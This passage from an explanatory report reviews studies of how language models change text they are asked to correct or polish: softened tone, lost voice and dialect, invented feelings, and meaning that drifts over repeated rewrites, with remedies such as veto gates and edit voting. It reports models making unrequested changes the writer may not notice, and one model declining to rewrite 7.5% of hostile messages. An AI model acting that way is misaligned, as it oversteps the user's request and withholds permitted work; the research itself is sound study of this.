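| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Dashes | +326% |

Dashes were rare to begin with, but the share of stories with at least one rose from 26% to 72%.

To compare features measured on different scales, van Nuenen divided each average change by a standard deviation, which measures how much the texts normally vary. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as a large change. The average was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the overall average from 1.11 to 0.76, but most features still moved in the same direction. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length, which reversed for GPT-5.4 and Claude.

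One of the stories, about a break-up, ends "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4's improved version ends "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying," which expresses the same feeling but makes the writer sound more composed.

The models also used fewer words such as "because", more abstract nouns such as "realization" and more phrases such as "looking back". This made a story told from the middle of events read more like one told by somebody who had already made sense of them. Sometimes a model made up feelings. One writer had become worried about a stranger online and sent them a message. Claude was asked to keep the writer's voice but added "Something inside me shifted."

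Van Nuenen also tested whether a program could match each rewritten story to its original among all 300, using only features of style. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, while guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. These low rates are hard to interpret, because such short texts give the program little evidence and the study had no human edits for comparison. A human editor free to improve the stories would also have changed their style.

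The study had no human readers, so it can't show which of these changes people would notice. Writers do seem to notice some of them. In the trial with 100 writers by Abdulhai and colleagues, those who relied heavily on the chatbot felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though the chatbot had generated much of the text.

### What a reader can still tell about the sender

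Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, looked at tone from the reader's side. They treat polishing as a channel between two people. A sender in some state s, such as anger, writes a message m. A model turns it into a polished message Π(m), and a reader tries to work out s from the polished text alone. The researchers compared how well this works with and without the polishing:

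retention = corr(reading of Π(m), s) / corr(reading of m, s)

Here "corr" is a correlation that measures how well the reader ranks messages, for example from least to most hostile. The value of s comes from people's ratings of the original messages. The readers were programs trained on human-written text.

For instance, the program's readings of online comments had a correlation of 0.830 with people's ratings of how toxic the comments were. After the open model Llama 3.1 8B polished the comments, the correlation fell to 0.345, so the retention was 0.345/0.830, or 42%.

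In one pair of comments, people rated the first 0.17 for toxicity and the second 0.89. The program gave the originals 0.33 and 0.93, but it gave Llama's polished versions 0.04 and 0.01, so the more toxic comment now scored slightly lower than the other. Llama changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon", for example, to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

Chen and Chen tested Llama and three Qwen models, all small and open, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The main request was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." They also asked most of the models to make messages more professional, to keep the tone, or to fix only the grammar, spelling and punctuation. The table shows how much of three signals the models kept.

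| Model and request | Words changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept | Strength of emotion kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, polish | 10% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B, more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, polish | 36% | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, more professional | 63% | 28% | 42% | 80% |

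The grammar-only task was the closest to a correction request, and in it both models kept at least 98% of every social signal tested, which also included irony, empathy and distress. Qwen3-14B did little damage even when asked to polish, because it changed only a tenth of the words.

Across all the models and requests, each additional tenth of the words changed cost 9.7 points of the toxicity signal and 7.8 points of the politeness signal. Irony, empathy, topic and whether a message was positive or negative each lost less than one point. (These rates use the share of words changed in each set of messages, so they don't fit the averages in the table exactly.)

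The effect on tone depends on the kind of change as well as the amount. Chen and Chen also used a program to translate the messages into German and back, which changed 21% of the words but kept 92% of the toxicity signal. A translation program is not designed to make messages nicer. When asked to polish the messages, Llama removed profanity from 82% of those that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%. It also declined to rewrite 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity test, nearly all of them hostile, and the retention figures exclude these.

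Retention depends only on the order of the messages, so it would still be 100% if a model made every message equally more emotional. Llama's polishing did something similar with empathy. It kept 95% of the signal but made messages at both ends of the scale sound more empathetic. It also made calm writers sound distressed, and raised the distress in their messages more than in those of people who really were distressed. The grammar-only requests changed only 3% to 6% of the words, which left much less room for such shifts, but the retention figures can't rule them out.

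The experiment also used no commercial chatbots, and no people read the polished messages. A friend of the sender may be able to tell that something is wrong from a message that a program classifies as calm.

### Losses a reader can and can't undo

Readers may learn to allow for polishing. If everyone's emails become more polite, people might start to read a slightly cool email as real annoyance. Whether this works depends on how the model changes the messages, as in this made-up example, which rates hostility from 0 to 10.

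| Hostility of the original | After model A | After model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |

Model A lowers everything by two points, so a reader who knows this can add them back. Model B makes all three messages equally mild, so even a reader who knows the model well can't tell which sender was furious. Chen and Chen call the first kind of change a shift and the second a collapse.

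To separate the two, they trained new programs on polished messages. For toxicity after Llama's polishing, the correlation rose from 0.345 to 0.533, against 0.830 for the original comments. The new program therefore recovered 39% of what the old one had lost:

(0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345) ≈ 0.39

For politeness, the share was 54%. When the researchers instead told a language model that an AI had polished the comments and asked it to judge the original writer, the model recovered only 6% of the toxicity loss.

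These results make it likely that much of the information is gone from Llama's versions. They don't prove that all of the remaining 61% is gone, because each program learned from at most 4,000 messages and a better one might find clues it missed. A human reader may also have earlier messages from the same person to compare them with.

After polishing, differences in hostility among the milder comments shrank to about 59% of their original size. Among the more hostile comments, they shrank to about 6%, so a rude comment and a vicious one came out almost equally hostile.

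Chen and Chen point out that angry writing and careless writing often look alike. Three exclamation marks might come from anger or from habit, so a model that deletes them to tidy the text may also remove the writer's anger. Asking the model to fix grammar avoids much of this problem, since swearing and shouting are rarely grammatical errors.

### Traces of who wrote it

Voice is harder to measure than tone because there is no rating scale for how much a text sounds like its writer. But researchers can test whether a program can still identify something about the writer from the edited text.

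Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, did this with 450 essays by learners of English, covering nine native languages. They had GPT-4o guess each writer's native language, and repeated the test with Qwen3.6-Plus. They first hid names, places and foreign words, so that a mention of Tokyo, for example, wouldn't reveal the answer. A random guess would be right 11% of the time.

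| Version of the essay | GPT-4o right | Qwen3.6-Plus right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 75.6% |
| Minimal correction by a human expert | 85.1% | 65.6% |
| Minimal correction by a specialised program | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to fix the errors | 64.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to make it natural and fluent | 28.7% | 25.3% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, expert correction lowered the score by only about four points, so most of the clues can't have been errors. One Hindi speaker wrote about learners who search "the way how to learn english". The human correction was "for the way to learn English", which is grammatical but a little unusual, and the researchers suggest it may reflect a Hindi sentence pattern. GPT-4o mini's correction was "for ways to learn English", which removes the pattern. When asked for fluent English, the model wrote about "ways to improve their skills".

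The fourth row is the most relevant here. It shows how GPT-4o mini responded to "Improve my English grammar and fix my errors", which many people might type when they want a correction. The result scored another 20 points lower than the human correction. Measured by word error rate, it was also twice as far from the human expert's version (26.3%) as the learners' uncorrected essays were (13.0%). Some of the differences must be valid alternative repairs, but this is still strong evidence of rewording that the errors didn't require.

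This looks much worse than the grammar-only results from Chen and Chen. One likely reason is that Chen and Chen told their models to change nothing else, while Uluslu and colleagues set no such limit. Learners' essays also contain more errors than most online comments, so a model has more occasions to reword sentences. A signal such as hostility can also survive edits that remove an unusual turn of phrase. GPT-4o mini was an old, small model by December 2026, and neither study shows how current chatbots compare.

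Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested whether a program could still identify authors after a language model edited their writing. The program, which uses short runs of letters and words, identified the right author 81% of the time on unedited blog posts by 50 people. After a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, corrected only the grammar and spelling, the program's accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. On work emails by 20 people, it fell by 3.7 points, which could be due to chance.

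Rewriting the posts for clarity and professionalism did far more damage. The score of a second program, which is more sensitive to style, fell from 81.5% to 15%. The losses were nearly as large when GPT-4o mini or Gemini Flash rewrote the posts.

The 5-point figure may understate the effect of correction, since it comes from the program that lost less after heavy rewriting. The more sensitive program lost 15 points when a conventional grammar corrector edited the posts. Even a perfect corrector would probably lower that program's score, because people repeat their own mistakes. Somebody who always writes "definately" becomes a little harder to recognise once a model has fixed the spelling, but they asked for that correction.

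Rewriting can also make a writer sound like a different kind of person. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite texts by people whose age, gender, politics or personality was known. Programs trained to guess these traits from the originals scored about 0.06 lower on the rewrites, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they guessed wrong, they tended to guess that the writer was older, male, politically liberal or less empathetic. The pattern was similar when the request was about syntax and grammar. All three models are several generations old.

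The result for empathy and Chen and Chen's finding that polished messages sounded more empathetic can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and Chen used a program to judge the feeling in a message, while Sourati and colleagues used programs to predict what kind of person had written it. A message can contain more sympathetic words but fewer of the writing habits that empathetic people tend to have.

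Dialect is also part of a writer's voice, and losing it can hurt. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools such as autocorrect, Google Docs and ChatGPT. Several complained that the tools changed their slang or didn't recognise it. One expected a corrector to suggest "flake" for "fleek" (as in "on fleek", meaning "perfect"), and said of such tools that "it wasn't built for us".

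Many of the same people liked the tools' help with sounding professional, and some disliked it when ChatGPT tried to imitate their way of writing. One compared the result to the dialogue in films from the 1970s. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites a related finding that Black users want to choose when a model uses the dialect. A correction that leaves the writer's dialect alone respects that choice and doesn't require the model to imitate anyone.

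### Is softening a failure or a service?

Chen and Chen count lost hostility as a loss of information, but many people would call it an improvement. Someone who asks a model to polish a message may want it to sound less angry.

There is good evidence that softer messages can help. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people in October 2022 to discuss gun policy online with someone who disagreed with them. In some conversations, OpenAI's GPT-3 regularly gave one person three alternative versions of a message they were about to send. These versions were more polite, restated the other person's point or acknowledged their view. The sender could use one, edit it or keep the original.

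People accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Participants rated the conversations as improved, and people became more willing to respect their opponents' right to disagree, especially those whose partner had the assistant. Their views on gun policy didn't change. The topics of the messages also stayed the same, but that is a weak test of whether the meaning did, since two messages about background checks can say quite different things.

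Softening can also protect the sender. An employee may not want a manager to know how upset they are, and a job applicant may not want to reveal their native language. Malik and Awan acknowledge that being harder to identify can be good for privacy. People asked friends to tone down angry letters long before chatbots existed, and few would say the recipient had a right to see the first draft.

Anger is often part of the message. Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord, "The heating is STILL broken and I'm sick of asking!!" A model returns "The heating is still not working, and I have asked about this several times." The second version makes the same complaint, but a landlord with 20 emails to answer may well leave it until last. The tenant won't know why, especially if they asked only for a spelling check.

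Chen and Chen simulated this kind of sorting with online comments. Half of the senders had used Llama to polish their comments, and a program then looked for the most hostile tenth of senders. It found 73% of the hostile senders who hadn't polished their comments and only 6% of those who had. Moderators would lose a useful warning about which users are likely to threaten someone later, although comments without insults do less harm to readers.

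A model can also remove a feeling entirely. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) tested whether Apple's rewriting tools could hide a writer's emotions from other AI models. One text read "I'm grabbing a minute to post; I feel greedy and wrong." In the "Professional" version, the writer feels "compelled to share my thoughts" and no longer expresses guilt. That may protect the writer's privacy, but a friend reading it wouldn't know anything was wrong.

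Recipients may also mind not knowing how much of the kindness came from the sender. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this worry, which other researchers have named "Empathy Fog". The paper's system suggests a revision when one partner in a couple types something aggressive. In tests with 18 couples, the most empathetic version worked best in simulated arguments, but a more neutral version had advantages in real ones because it required less thought from people who were already upset.

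Softening is easiest to defend when the writer decides whether to use it. Argyle and colleagues let people send their original message. *LLMediator* (2023) describes a tool for settling disputes online, in which GPT-4 rewrites inflammatory messages and the user picks which version to send. Its designers considered this less risky than forcing users to be polite. In these systems, the writer knows that the new version is milder, so the change is a service even if it removes a lot of anger.

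When a chatbot is asked only to correct a message, softening its tone is a failure, even if the recipient would have preferred the softer version. The writer didn't ask for the change and may not notice it. The writer may also have a good reason to be angry that doesn't appear in the one message the chatbot was given.

A request to "polish" a message is harder to judge, because the word could mean anything from fixing commas to removing insults. Given the same request, Qwen3-14B removed profanity from about a quarter of the messages that contained it, and Llama from about four-fifths. A user who swears on purpose would have to reread the message to check whether the profanity was removed.

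## Meaning drift over repeated rewrites

People often put the same text through a chatbot more than once. Someone might ask it to correct a report's grammar, ask for a shorter version a day later, then add a paragraph and ask for another grammar check. Each change can be too small to worry about, as in this constructed example.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft | The new schedule might reduce some delays. |
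| 1 | The new schedule may reduce some delays. |
| 2 | The new schedule may reduce delays. |
| 3 | The new schedule should reduce delays. |
| 4 | The new schedule will reduce delays. |

A user who compares each version only with the one before it might accept all four changes, even though together they turn a possibility in the draft into a promise in version 4. Meaning drift is a change in meaning that builds up like this over successive rewrites, or that shifts many texts in the same direction.

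### Why errors build up

If the user pastes the latest version into a new chat, the model doesn't have the original. Nothing in the pasted text shows that the draft said "might" or "some", so the model has no basis for restoring them.

Wrong substitutions are just as hard to undo. If a model changes the name "Marthe" to "Martha", the next rewrite starts from a correctly spelled, common name, and the best evidence of what the user meant is gone. Later rewrites will probably keep the mistake.

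Suppose that each rewrite has a probability p of damaging a particular claim, and that nothing repairs the damage. The chance that the claim survives n rewrites is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, the claim has a 98% chance of surviving one rewrite but only a 67% chance of surviving 20.

Changes in meaning also add up faster when they go in the same direction. If each of 25 rewrites made a text one step more or less certain at random, the text would typically end up about √25 = 5 steps from where it started, compared with 25 steps if every rewrite made it more certain. Single rewrites raise certainty more often than they lower it, so the changes may not cancel out.

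This arithmetic assumes that every rewrite is equally risky. A model might instead make most of its changes in the first round and then leave its own wording alone. A perfect corrector would do this, because its output would have no errors left to fix. If C(x) is the corrected version of a text x, then:

C(C(x)) = C(x)

### Twenty edits that should cancel out

The largest test of repeated editing is DELEGATE-52, which Laban, Schnabel and Neville published in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026). It contains documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and Python code.

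The editing tasks come in pairs that undo each other. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final file has the same content as the original, so the researchers don't need a human-made reference. Each step is a new session in which the model sees only the current files. Ten pairs make 20 interactions.

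For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the content of the original and final documents. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Changing "200 g of butter" to "0.2 kg" doesn't lower the score, but changing it to "800 g" lowers it a lot.

The table gives the average scores, as percentages, for four of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
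|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and all 19 models lost an average of about 50%. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

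Scores after two interactions were a poor guide to scores after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two interactions (91.5% and 91.1%), but after 20 they scored 48.3% and 64.1%.

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models scored about six points lower on average with the tools, even though a tool can change one line and leave the rest alone. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models still wrote out files themselves more often than they edited them with code, and they processed two to five times as much input.

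### Why the loss slows down

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content through the first pair of edits. If it had kept the same share each time, its score after ten pairs would have been:

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

The real score was 71.5%, so the loss slowed down. The first pair of edits cost 5.7 points and the last cost only 0.6.

Differences between documents could produce this result even if the model didn't become more careful with its own text. Suppose that six documents in ten never lose anything, and that the other four lose 14.25% of their remaining content with every pair of edits. The average content left is 94.3% after one pair and 69% after ten, which is close to the real result, although those four documents lose content at the same rate throughout.

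The real damage was also uneven. Drops of ten points or more in a single pair of edits made up 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss, but about 45% of its runs never had one. The model often kept a document nearly intact for several rounds and then damaged it badly in one. A user who finds nothing wrong in the first few versions therefore can't assume that the next one will be fine.

Repetition also explains some of the slowdown. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of tasks, so the later rounds repeated earlier ones. In a separate test on a smaller set of documents, GPT-5.4 kept 87% of the content when it repeated one pair of tasks ten times, but 67% when it worked through a mixture of tasks. Laban and colleagues conclude that new kinds of task introduce new mistakes, while a model that repeats one task settles into a fairly stable pattern.

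The loss slowed but continued when the researchers extended the mixed test to 100 interactions. GPT-5.4 fell from 73% after 20 interactions to 59% after 100.

Longer documents also degraded more. In a test on five of the fields, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% of documents of about 10,000. Repeatedly editing a short email should therefore be less risky than repeatedly editing a long report.

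### Damage that similarity scores miss

Writing 52 comparison programs was a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether general measures would have found the same damage. They tried counting shared text, comparing embeddings and asking GPT-5.4 to rate how well the two documents matched in meaning.

They looked closely at about 4,600 cases in which the original and final documents had similar lengths, because any measure can detect when half a document is missing. Of the general measures, GPT-5.4's ratings had the highest correlation with the specialised scores on these cases, at 0.474. Squaring that figure shows that the ratings accounted for about 22% of the variation in damage. On the full set of 9,851 cases, the correlation was 0.634 and the share about 40%.

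The embeddings and the model judges tended to give too high a score to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors. The specialised programs must have missed some errors too, so the general measure wasn't wrong in every disagreement.

This weakness matters most for the best models. Weaker models mainly deleted content, which a user may notice because the document shrinks. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, deletions accounted for only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest was content that remained but was wrong. If a model alters one payment in an account book, the length and topic stay the same, so a reader would have to check the figures to find the error.

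### What DELEGATE-52 shows about correction

The paper attracted a lot of attention, and in May 2026 the researchers published a clarification. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. Microsoft says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and field-specific tools, and that the experiment's basic tools don't represent such systems. The clarification puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and at under 1% on average for Python.

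Microsoft sells AI products, so it has an interest in a milder reading of the results. But the original paper had already described its tool setup as basic. The clarification doesn't withdraw any of the numbers or measure how much better a commercial system would do.

The results apply much less to correction than the paper's title might suggest. To split a set of accounts into files and merge them again, the model has to move nearly everything in the document, whereas fixing a typo mostly involves copying the text unchanged. GPT-5.2 did slightly better at small local changes than at reorganising a whole document, which suggests that corrections would do less damage.

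DELEGATE-52 can't test a correction request directly, because its method needs edits that a second instruction can exactly reverse, and no instruction could tell a model to put a writer's original typos back in the right places. For the same reason, the researchers left out requests such as "improve the writing style", which have many good answers. Their comparison programs also ignore most changes of wording, so the scores don't show how much of a writer's voice would survive.

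The models in the test date from March 2026 or earlier. Scores had risen from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months, so the newer models of December 2026 would probably lose less.

### The telephone game

In the children's game of telephone, a message often changes as players whisper it along a line. Researchers have run the same game with language models, using ordinary prose.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver's load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. When Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back, it was nearly intact after two rounds. By the tenth, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in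 compensation after an accident and an explosion.

Over repeated rewrites, the "fine" became a "payment", "rock" permanently replaced the "slabs", and the lorry was lost. Each rewrite started from the previous version, which seemed reasonable, so the model had no way to recover the original details.

Translating through French, German or Dutch did much less damage than translating through Thai. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen less text in some languages during training. When two small models shared a chain that used French, Thai, Chinese and German, only about 5% of the facts in the English version still matched the original after ten rounds.

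Drift also happened without translation. The researchers had three models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times and told them to preserve the full meaning. The texts steadily lost accuracy, and the loss hadn't levelled off by the end. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and they had to change the wording every time, whereas a model asked to correct text can leave a sentence alone.

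The loss of accuracy also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. When Llama repeatedly translated English texts into French and back at a temperature close to zero, the texts lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. At a temperature of 1, they kept losing accuracy.

### Different texts moving towards the same point

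Repeated rewriting can also make different texts more alike. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites. They used six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and asked them either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. At each step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

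They looked for attractors, which are values that texts move towards from different starting points. To find one, they fitted a straight line to the values before and after a chain:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings every text closer to the value I/(1 − s), and this happens faster the closer s is to 0.

For example, if I is 60 words and s is 0.4, a 200-word text would end the chain at 140 words and a 50-word text at 80. If the chains continued, both texts would approach 60/0.6 = 100 words.

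Perez and colleagues found the strongest pull for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost zero. This fits with how a single polish can remove a writer's anger. The pull was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they could continue it freely. A request for corrections is even more restrictive than one for rephrasing, so its pull should be weaker still, but the researchers didn't test this.

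Many of the changes became clear only after several steps, so testing a single rewrite can be misleading. When asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic output than Llama 3 8B after one step, but much more toxic output after nine.

### Do texts settle down?

Two other experiments asked whether repeated rewriting ever reaches a version that the model leaves alone.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4o, paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The texts usually alternated between two versions rather than settling on one, so each version resembled the one from two rounds before. In a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o mini changed "in this way" and "safeguard" to "in this manner" and "protection", then changed them back.

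This makes sense for paraphrasing, because the model has to change something each time and its previous wording is an obvious alternative. The researchers report a similar pattern for polishing, where an average of about 14% of characters would need editing to turn one version into the version two rounds later. This suggests that the wording stopped changing much, but it doesn't prove that polished texts switch back and forth, since a text that hardly changed at all would also give a low figure.

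A more recent experiment comes closest to a repeated correction request. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (July 2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They asked for clearer and more concise writing, not just corrections, but they also told the model to preserve every claim, avoid needless synonyms and leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as possible.

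Most of the changes came early. With the temperature at zero, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds.

At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts reached such a version at some point. But only 56% came through the final round unchanged, so some of the others must have started changing again. The researchers described the average change in round t with a curve:

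change ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

The first part shrinks by about 60% with every round, while the 0.007 stays constant. In an abstract of 1,500 characters, 0.007 amounts to about ten characters a round. Most such changes would be harmless, such as a different hyphen, but ten characters are enough to turn "may" into "will".

The evidence that the abstracts kept their meaning is weak. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first and final versions of ten abstracts. It judged that all ten had kept their meaning and preferred the final version every time. No human experts checked the claims, and DELEGATE-52 showed that a model judge can easily miss serious errors in a text that looks right.

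### Repeating a correction request

None of these experiments repeated a plain request to fix the grammar, so the rate of drift from repeated corrections is unknown. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that a good model would soon run out of things to change, especially if the user asked only for corrections. But in the Chinese proofreading tests, Kimi-K2.5 made more unnecessary edits when it corrected a text twice, perhaps because the two passes had different tasks.

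In DELEGATE-52, too, mixing tasks did much more damage than repeating one task. Asking for a grammar check, then a shorter version, then a more formal one is therefore probably riskier than asking for three grammar checks. Each new request gives the model a reason to reword sentences it would otherwise have left alone.

A text that has stopped changing can still be wrong. Once a rewrite has changed "county" to "country" in the library sentence, a perfect grammar checker would return the sentence unchanged every time, and the user might therefore assume it is right.

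## What reduces unwanted changes, and what this shows about their causes

Four explanations for unwanted edits have come up repeatedly:

- A chatbot rewrites the whole text, so it can change any word.
- It prefers likely words to rare ones.
- Its training rewarded polished prose.
- A request for corrections implies that the text contains errors.

Most remedies act on one of these causes more than the others, so their results are evidence about the causes. For example, if a model stopped over-correcting when it no longer had to write out the whole text, that requirement was probably the cause.

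### Rewriting the whole text

Rewriting can't be the only cause of over-correction. The models that Kai and colleagues tested on Chinese professional writing only had to list their changes, and they still changed text that had no errors.

Kai and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure, in which the model works as an agent. It first lists what it needs to check in the paragraph, then takes these points one at a time, searching the web where necessary. With each edit, it submits the exact words to be replaced, and a program accepts the edit only if those words occur exactly once in the original. If a paragraph contains "cost" twice, an edit that quotes only "cost" fails, and the model has to try again with more of the sentence.

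The table compares the agent with a single correction pass that also had web search.

| Model | Edits per 100 clean characters, one pass | Edits per 100 clean characters, agent | Errors corrected, one pass | Errors corrected, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.09 | 0.39 | 66% | 70% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 66% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 61% | 53% |

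Every model made fewer unnecessary edits as an agent, but the drop ranged from about a tenth to about two-thirds. Qwen3-235B still made more than twice as many as it had with plain instructions and no search (0.34). GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B also missed more errors as agents, and working as an agent takes more time and computing power than a single pass.

The check on each edit's location probably explains little of the improvement. It stops a model from editing words that aren't in the text, but it would still allow an unnecessary change from "close" to "shut". Kai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the list, which makes the model decide what is wrong before it starts editing.

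Rewriting also has an advantage, because it lets the model use the whole context. In *Rewrite, Then Veto*, Fonseca Cacho (2026) showed this with scanned historical documents from the competition that the French national library and Mistral won. Fonseca Cacho told Qwen3-8B exactly where the errors were and asked it to replace each one, which raised the share of wrong characters from 2.75% to 5.62%. In nearly a thousand cases, the model repeated the faulty words and then copied some of the text that followed. When the same model rewrote each passage in full, without knowing where the errors were, the share fell from the original 2.75% to 2.47%. Undoing every edit that didn't touch a real error lowered it further, to 2.29%. Qwen3-8B is a small model, so a larger one might do better with isolated errors.

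### A veto on each edit

To undo the right edits, Fonseca Cacho used the correct text, which nobody has for a document that still needs correcting. The paper's practical remedy is a "veto gate", a small model that guesses which edits to undo:

1. A large model rewrites the scanned passage in full.
2. A program aligns the rewrite with the original, character by character, and groups neighbouring differences into blocks.
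3. The gate, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads each block with 60 characters of context on either side and estimates the probability that the change is helpful.
4. The program keeps the change if the probability is above about 0.5, and otherwise restores the original characters.

In symbols, the two texts look like this:

original = u₀ B₁ u₁ B₂ u₂ …

rewrite = u₀ B′₁ u₁ B′₂ u₂ …

The stretches marked u are the same in both texts, and the large model replaces each B with a B′. The gate selects either B or B′ for every block. Suppose a scan has "the olde towne hafl" and the large model returns "the old town hall". The gate should restore "olde" and "towne", which are old spellings, and keep "hall", which corrects a scanning error.

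The gate was trained on edits by two Qwen3 models, with each edit labelled by whether it brought the text closer to the correct version. In the first test, it lowered the error rates of all five rewriting models, including two whose edits were not in its training data, by 0.26 to 0.44 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-72B, the error rate was 1.49% without the gate and 1.06% with it, compared with 2.26% in the uncorrected scans.

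The gate also lowered the error rates of three of the four competition teams, but it raised the winner's from 0.50% to 0.65%. Fonseca Cacho explains that the gate had been tuned for less accurate systems. Such a gate can harm a more accurate system, which makes fewer bad edits for it to remove. Suppose a gate wrongly rejects 10% of good edits and rightly rejects 80% of bad ones. If 60 of a system's 100 edits are good, the gate rejects 6 good edits and 32 bad ones. If 95 are good, it rejects 9.5 good edits and only 4 bad ones.

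A gate like this also can't add a correction that the large model missed. The competition's scoring ignored capital letters and punctuation, so the results don't show how well the gate would prevent unwanted changes to them.

### A preference for likely text

Having a model correct the same sentence several times can help show why it makes unwanted edits. The edits would differ each time if they were random slips, but recur if they came from a steady preference for certain words.

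Goto and colleagues published a remedy in May 2026 that helps to separate the two. The model corrects a sentence several times, with some randomness, and a program keeps only the edits that recur. Goto and colleagues expected this to favor necessary edits, because there are usually few ways to fix an error and many ways to reword a sentence. If k is the number of attempts, or candidates, and τ is the threshold, the rule is:

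count(e) = the number of the k candidates that contain edit e

keep e if count(e) ≥ τ

Take the library sentence again, "The conty may close two libaries if costs rises." Suppose that a model produces these three candidates:

1. The county may shut two libraries if costs rise.
2. The county may soon close two libraries if the cost rises.
3. The county will close two libraries if costs rise.

| Edit | Candidates that contain it | Count |
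|---|---|---|
| conty → county | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| libaries → libraries | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| rises → rise | 1, 3 | 2 |
| close → shut | 1 | 1 |
| add "soon" | 2 | 1 |
| costs → the cost | 2 | 1 |
| may → will | 3 | 1 |

A threshold of two gives the correct sentence, "The county may close two libraries if costs rise." Choosing the best of the three candidates would still have left an unrequested change in the text, because each contains one. A threshold of three leaves "costs rises" uncorrected, because the candidates contain two different valid fixes and neither appears in all three. A threshold of one accepts every edit, including both fixes, so the sentence ends "if the cost rise".

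Each model produced eight candidates, and Goto and colleagues used separate sentences to choose the threshold for each set of texts. For CWEB-G, a collection of English web text with few errors, the best threshold was eight out of eight for all three general models.

| Model on CWEB-G | Precision, one attempt | Precision, voting | Recall, one attempt | Recall, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 37.9% | 61.5% | 33.1% |
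| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4% | 40.8% | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.0% | 42.0% | 53.5% | 46.8% |

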